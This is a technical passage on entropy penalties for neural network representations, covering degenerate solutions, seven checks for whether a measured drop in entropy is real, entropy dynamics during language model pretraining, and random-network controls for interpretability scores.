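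The representation really has fewer states and keeps everything the task needs, but it may contain none of the concepts that someone hoped to find. Suppose a network admits people to a theatre if they have a ticket or work there. If the four combinations of these facts are equally frequent, a layer that represents both facts has an entropy of 2 bits. A layer that represents only the decision has an entropy of 0.81 bits and the same task loss. The second layer therefore has a lower total loss for any positive λ, even though "has a ticket" and "works here" are the concepts that explain the decision.

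These concepts may still exist in earlier layers, because those layers have to compute the decision from something. A penalty on one layer rewards the network for finishing the computation before that layer, so the concepts could move to earlier layers without becoming simpler. It is an open question whether this happens in training.

### Next words and later words

A language model outputs a distribution over the next token, so the lowest-entropy representation at the last layer groups contexts by this distribution. In practice, two contexts almost never have exactly the same distribution, so allowing no extra loss would merge very few of them. How much the representation is simplified depends mostly on how much extra loss one allows.

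Earlier layers may also have to keep information that is useless for predicting the next token but matters afterwards, because attention lets later positions read them. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* distinguishes states that optimally predict only the next symbol from states that optimally predict futures of every length. The causal states, which group pasts by their distribution over entire futures, are the unique set of the second kind with the lowest entropy. *Computational Mechanics* proves that they are minimal sufficient statistics for the future.

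A simple process shows the difference. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and starts again. An observer who knows where each group of three begins can be in five situations:

| Seen so far | Share of the time | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | random |
| 0 | 1/6 | random |
| 1 | 1/6 | random |
| two equal bits | 1/6 | 0 |
| two different bits | 1/6 | 1 |

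Grouping by the next bit merges the first three rows and gives an entropy of 1.25 bits. But after a single 0 or 1, the observer has to remember that bit to predict the third bit. Grouping by the whole future keeps all five rows separate and gives 2.25 bits.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on this process. The input doesn't show at the start where the groups begin, which raises the number of distinct states of knowledge to 36, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The last layer did not represent these states, but all the layers together did. The geometry recovered from the activations matched the geometry of these states much better (R² = 0.95) than that of the next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). So even without an entropy penalty, this network's last layer dropped distinctions that the other layers kept.

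It is hard to predict what information a particular middle layer needs to keep, because later positions can get the same information from other layers or recompute it from the original tokens. The optimum for one layer depends on what the rest of the network stores and computes.

### When the input determines the label

In many classification tasks, each input has exactly one correct label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the usual weighted sum behaves badly in such tasks. The paper mainly analyzes I(X;Z) and extends the analysis to H(Z).

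As with the discrete codes earlier, a constant representation is best when λ is above 1. For λ between 0 and 1, the total loss H(Y) − I(Y;Z) + λH(Z) is at least λH(Y), because I(Y;Z) cannot exceed H(Z) or H(Y). A representation that copies the label reaches this value, so it is optimal for every such λ. With ten equally frequent digits, the entropy of the best solution is about 3.3 bits when λ is below 1 and zero when λ is above 1. Adjusting λ can't single out a representation with four broad groups of digits, because that representation is optimal only at λ = 1, where every other way of merging the digits has the same total loss.

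A hard limit on the task loss avoids this in principle, but Kolchinsky and colleagues consider it difficult to enforce in practice. They propose squaring the compression term instead:

task loss + λH(Z)²

If the representation merges whole classes and has entropy h, then I(Y;Z) = h and the total is H(Y) − h + λh². This is lowest at h = 1/(2λ), so the optimal entropy now depends on λ. For λ = ¼, it is 2 bits. With ten equally frequent digits, the closest achievable entropy is 1.97 bits, obtained by merging the digits into four groups of 3, 3, 2 and 2.

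They tested the version with I(X;Z) on MNIST, using a layer of two units with added noise. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed one when the compression term had no weight, ten compact clusters, and a single cluster for all images. The jump from ten clusters to one came at a weight of about 0.45, well below the theoretical threshold of 1. They attributed this difference to practical details of the optimization. The squared objective gave ten clusters at a weight of 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

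Squaring doesn't make the groups meaningful. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same weight grouped the digits differently. If the classes are equally frequent, merging border collies with teapots gives the same objective value as merging them with golden retrievers, because entropy doesn't account for similarity between classes.

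The original information bottleneck, which penalizes I(X;Z), has even less interesting solutions. A representation that copies the label with probability α and otherwise outputs zero is optimal for its level of compression, even though it compresses by discarding the label at random. Penalizing H(Z) instead rules this out, because the randomness adds entropy.

Labels that are almost determined by the input cause nearly the same problems. The argument is weaker for language models, because several next words can usually follow a given context.

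### Choosing what to preserve

Reversibility and a limit on task loss fail in opposite ways. Suppose the camera at the theatre door adds eight random bits of noise to each image. A reversible code must then use 10 bits, eight of them for noise. Because all 1,024 combinations are equally frequent, a code that mixes the ticket with the noise scores as well as one that gives the ticket its own unit. Minimizing entropy under a limit on task loss instead removes both the noise and the ticket.

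Approximate reconstruction lies in between, but it keeps information about the ticket only if the ticket changes the image more than the noise does. Rate reduction with inputs grouped by decision can keep variation among the people admitted, but its objective doesn't favor differences in tickets over noise.

Keeping the task-loss limit and changing the task may be more useful. If the network must also output whether each person has a ticket, the lowest-entropy representation has three groups: people with a ticket, staff without one, and people who are not admitted. It has 1.5 bits of entropy and no noise. It separates staff without a ticket from everyone else, but doesn't record whether a ticket holder is also on the staff, because the new task doesn't depend on that.

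## Checking that a measured drop in entropy is real

Every constraint described so far still allows some degenerate solution, so a drop in entropy should be checked in the trained network. Most of the checks take little compute. They compare the penalized network with an unpenalized one that has the same architecture and training data, using the same inputs for both.

### Seven checks

1. Rescale the activations. Multiply the layer's activations by 10, divide the next layer's weights by 10, and measure the entropy again. The outputs stay the same, so a measure that moves can also fall without any change in what the network computes. If it does move, bring both networks to the same scale before comparing them.
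2. Recompute the entropy with measures that training did not use. After a penalty on binned entropy, for example, look at the effective rank, the sum of the units' entropies, and several bin widths. The measures need not all fall together, but the pattern shows what kind of change took place.
3. Leave out the longest token vectors and the largest units, by the same rule in both networks. If most of the drop disappears, a few outliers caused it, as when researchers removed the first token's massive activation in LLaMA3 8B.
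4. Count the units that give the same output for every input, including those that are always on, and the codes that no input selects.
5. Compare the networks at equal task loss. A penalized network often performs a little worse, and an unpenalized network that performs equally badly may have the same entropy. Saving checkpoints of the unpenalized run makes it possible to find one with a matching loss.
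6. Add noise of a fixed size to the layer's activations, leave the later layers as they are, and see how fast accuracy falls as the noise grows. A steep fall means that the network relies on small differences between activations.
7. Freeze the network and train a fresh decoder to recover the input and any known concepts from the layer. Whitening the activations first is important, because a decoder with weight decay may otherwise miss information in directions with little variance.

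### The checks on one example

Suppose every input has four independent attributes, each with four equally frequent levels. That makes 256 equally frequent inputs and 8 bits of information. The label records which attributes are high, meaning at level 3 or 4, so there are 16 classes. In the unpenalized network, each unit in a layer of four linear units represents one attribute, taking the values −3, −1, 1 and 3.

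The penalty is a smooth version of the layer's joint binned entropy, with bins of width 2 and an edge at zero. It lowers this entropy from 8 bits to 4. Four different networks could give that result:

- In the shrunk network, all activations are a tenth of their former size.
- In the collapsed network, unit 3 is a copy of unit 1 plus a hundredth of its own former value, and unit 4 is a copy of unit 2 plus a hundredth of its own.
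- In the silenced network, units 3 and 4 always output zero.
- In the simplified network, each unit outputs 2.24 if its attribute is high and −2.24 if it is low, which keeps its variance at 5.

| Check | Unpenalized | Shrunk | Collapsed | Silenced | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint binned entropy | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| The same, at the original average power | 8 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
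| Sum of the units' binned entropies | 8 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Effective rank | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Silent units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cells in use, out of 256 | 256 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Task loss | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Accuracy with noise of standard deviation 0.05 | 100% | 96% | 37% | 25% | 100% |
| Accuracy with noise of standard deviation 0.5 | 96% | 18% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
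| Information a fresh decoder can recover | 8 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| High/low attributes it can recover | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Rescaling identifies the shrunk network, because its entropy returns to 8 bits. Noise of 0.05 also does the same damage to this network as noise of 0.5 does to the unpenalized network, as expected if only the units of measurement had changed.

The collapsed network has no silent units, no extra task loss and no loss of information, but its effective rank has halved and the sum of its units' entropies has not fallen. Very little noise destroys its predictions about attributes 3 and 4, because they depend on tiny differences between units. Leaving out unit 1 also exposes the duplication, because the collapsed layer still has 4 bits without it, whereas the shrunk and simplified layers fall to 3 bits and the silenced layer to 2.

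The silenced and simplified networks both keep 4 of the 8 bits, so the amount of information doesn't distinguish them. The silenced network has lost two attributes that the task needs, while the simplified network has lost only the exact levels. The simplified network also withstands noise better than the unpenalized one, because none of its activations lie close to zero, the threshold that the later layers use to separate high from low.

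The number of cells in use is 16 in all four penalized networks, so it says nothing about which change took place.

Results from a real network will be less clear-cut, because several of these changes can happen together. The average task loss barely reflects rare concepts, so they are worth testing separately with the fresh decoder. After a useful rearrangement, unlike in the simplified network, the decoder would still recover all 8 bits, and single units would predict single concepts better than before.

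### What ordinary training does to entropy

Entropy changes a great deal even in language models that were not trained to lower it. Li and colleagues found that effective rank fell, rose and fell again in the OLMo-2 and Pythia models while the training loss declined almost steadily. They measured effective rank on the last token of 15,000 web texts, mainly in the last layer, and saw the same phases in the intermediate layers. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of a further rise and fall later in training.

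If someone added an entropy penalty to such a model just before the second fall, effective rank would drop and the answers to factual questions would improve, but both would probably have happened without the penalty. Comparing the model with its own earlier checkpoint would attribute the effects of ordinary training to the penalty. Separating the two effects requires an unpenalized run on the same data.

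Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. The network first separates the frequent classes, and the representation then expands as predictions for them become more confident. When the rare classes begin to separate, there are too few dimensions for each class to have its own, so the network puts more of the new information into directions that are already large, and effective rank falls. This second fall disappeared when all classes were equally frequent or when every class could have its own dimension. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the representation only expanded. A change in the data, the layer width or the loss could therefore change the entropy as much as a penalty does.

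Conklin and colleagues used the soft entropy estimate described in the first section to track representations during pretraining. They divided the estimate by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of reference points, and averaged the result over layers to get a value between 0 and 1. They also used each layer's width to adjust how sharply the estimate assigns vectors to reference points. Without this adjustment, wider models would appear to have higher entropy, because almost all random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular to a given vector.

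These entropies give an estimate of how much information a model's representations contain about the preceding tokens and about the following ones. In OLMo-2 7B, both quantities rose early in training. Information about the current token then fell, while information about the following tokens stayed roughly the same. The 32B model also expanded and then compressed, but the 1B model compressed little.

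This estimate ignores the length of the vectors, so shrinking them all or making one token's vector very long cannot lower it much, but adding a large constant vector to every activation still could. Conklin and colleagues describe their values as relative to a particular sample of text, not as the model's true entropy, which is another reason to use the same inputs for every network.

Li and colleagues report the second fall in effective rank across the Pythia models, whereas Conklin and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training. Both findings can be right because they measured different quantities. Whether a model "compresses" therefore depends on the measure, even when the model is trained without an entropy penalty.

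Conklin and colleagues also compared their estimates with average performance on six benchmarks across 47 open models. Models with less information about the input tended to do better (correlation −0.38). The ratio of information about the following tokens to information about the input was a better predictor (0.52), although it did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (0.07). The researchers suggest that developers could use this ratio to choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop training. These correlations don't show whether the ratio would remain a good guide if developers trained models to improve it.

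### When the score becomes the target

*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on that question from small networks. The researchers trained 216 networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, some with a bottleneck penalty from Kirsch and colleagues and some without. (The settings they list give 162 combinations, not 216.) After training, they divided each unit's activations into ten bins and estimated how much information the last hidden layer carried about the input. They checked whether this estimate predicted the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on test data and on training data.

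| Score | Rank correlation with the gap, no penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the input, I(X;Z) | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| The same, once the label is known, I(X;Z\|Y) | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Information in the weights about the training data | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Greater compression weakly predicted better generalization in networks trained without the penalty, but this relationship almost disappeared when the penalty was added.

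With roughly 100 networks in each group, chance alone typically moves a rank correlation by about 0.1. The drop from 0.33 to −0.04 is probably real, but the drop from 0.24 to 0.03 could be chance. The information in the weights (last row of the table) also lost its predictive value, even though the penalty did not act on it directly. The penalty may have made the networks too similar for any score to rank them, rather than making compression in particular a worse measure. Comparing how much the generalization gap varied in the two groups would help decide between these explanations.

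In the same paper, the correlation was much stronger for networks trained without a penalty. Across 540 of these networks, trained on CIFAR-10, the average information about the input had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the generalization gap. However, the training loss alone had a correlation of −0.81, so the average information may largely reflect how closely each network fitted its training data. The task and the estimator also differed from those used for the penalized networks, so the contrast between the two groups is only suggestive.

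For a layer learned from the training data, their bound on the generalization gap grows with the sum of I(X;Z|Y) and the information that the weights up to that layer contain about the training set. A penalty can lower the first term while the second rises, so the bound may not shrink. For example, a layer could map every training example to its class by memorizing the examples, and its representation would look highly compressed.

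These experiments are small, and the same test should be repeated on large language models. This would mean training one group of models with an entropy penalty and another without it, then checking within each group whether lower entropy goes with better performance. Until then, a low entropy score is weak evidence of a better model if training optimized that score, even if lower entropy goes with better performance in models trained without the penalty.

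### Testing whether people can read the result

In the worked example's simplified network, each unit represents one attribute. Suppose a second network is identical except that unit 1 is positive when exactly one of attributes 1 and 2 is high. The later layers can compute attribute 1 from units 1 and 2. If the fresh decoder is nonlinear, every entry in the "simplified" column of the table stays the same, even though unit 1 no longer represents a single attribute.

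Researchers usually test a unit's readability by describing it from the inputs that activate it, then checking the description on new inputs. People can do this, as in the study of softmax linear units, or a language model can. Researchers can also intervene by changing the unit's activation and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts.

The altered network shows why both are useful. Unit 2 is perfectly described by "attribute 2 is high", but flipping its sign changes the network's answer about both attributes. Flipping unit 1 changes only the answer about attribute 1, even though that unit is awkward to describe.

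#### Untrained networks as a control

A high readability score means little unless it is compared with the score of an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to predict from each description which tokens activate the feature.

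Trained and random networks scored similarly in many settings, especially with the larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's input embeddings with fresh random noise for every token, and the scores fell nearly to chance. This suggests that the readable features of random networks come from the text. Words are already sparse and meaningful, and a random network preserves much of that structure.

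They did find a difference in how specific the features were. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only one or a few. This entropy tended to be lower in random networks. In trained networks it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. Choosing the network with the lowest such entropy would therefore often mean choosing the untrained one.

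One control for an entropy penalty should be an untrained network with the same architecture, tested in the same way. It shows how much of the readability comes from the data and the architecture. A network trained without the penalty is also needed, because only that comparison shows what the penalty added.

#### Random features in a trained network

A test that uses a sparse autoencoder also needs a control for the autoencoder itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. One version froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values. Another let them change, but kept their cosine similarity with the starting values at 0.8 or higher.

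The version with limited movement scored nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder on automated descriptions (0.88 against 0.90) and at least as well on a test of interventions. But it is not really a random control, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in learned directions.

The fixed random decoder is a stricter comparison, and only the intervention test showed a difference between it and the trained autoencoder. The two matched at predicting a concept from a single feature, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both at one sparsity level. The intervention test measures whether one fact about a city, such as its country, can be changed without changing others, such as its language. On that test, the random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74.

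Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Random features can even detect a real difference between two networks. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning using the features of a sparse autoencoder. When random directions replaced the learned features, the difference was still far larger than the variation between training runs, although this control used only one random set. If an autoencoder's features behave differently after an entropy penalty, that shows that the activations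 changed, but not that the features are meaningful.

#### How large a difference counts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a hypothesis to test against randomized networks. One applies the same method to B of them and computes

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If three of 99 randomized networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 0.04. With 19 randomized networks, p can't be lower than 0.05. The paper lists several ways to randomize, including new random weights for the whole network or for one block, random rotations of the representation, and shuffled labels. Using new weights tests whether training produced the readability, while using a random rotation tests whether the individual units matter. The rotation test is more relevant if the penalty was meant to give each unit one concept.

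The scores are also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different. The threshold was 0.016 for automated descriptions, 0.035 for predicting a concept from one feature, and 0.075 for how often an intervention changes the intended fact.

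Interventions can also mislead. Two of the benchmarks Chanin examined switch off features and measure the effect on a classifier. With the 500 most relevant features switched off, scores on both fell as the autoencoders trained, which would wrongly suggest that an untrained autoencoder is better. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs from three seeds each, and on several benchmarks a different design scored best with each seed. A comparison of networks with and without an entropy penalty could go wrong in the same way, so it needs several training runs of each.
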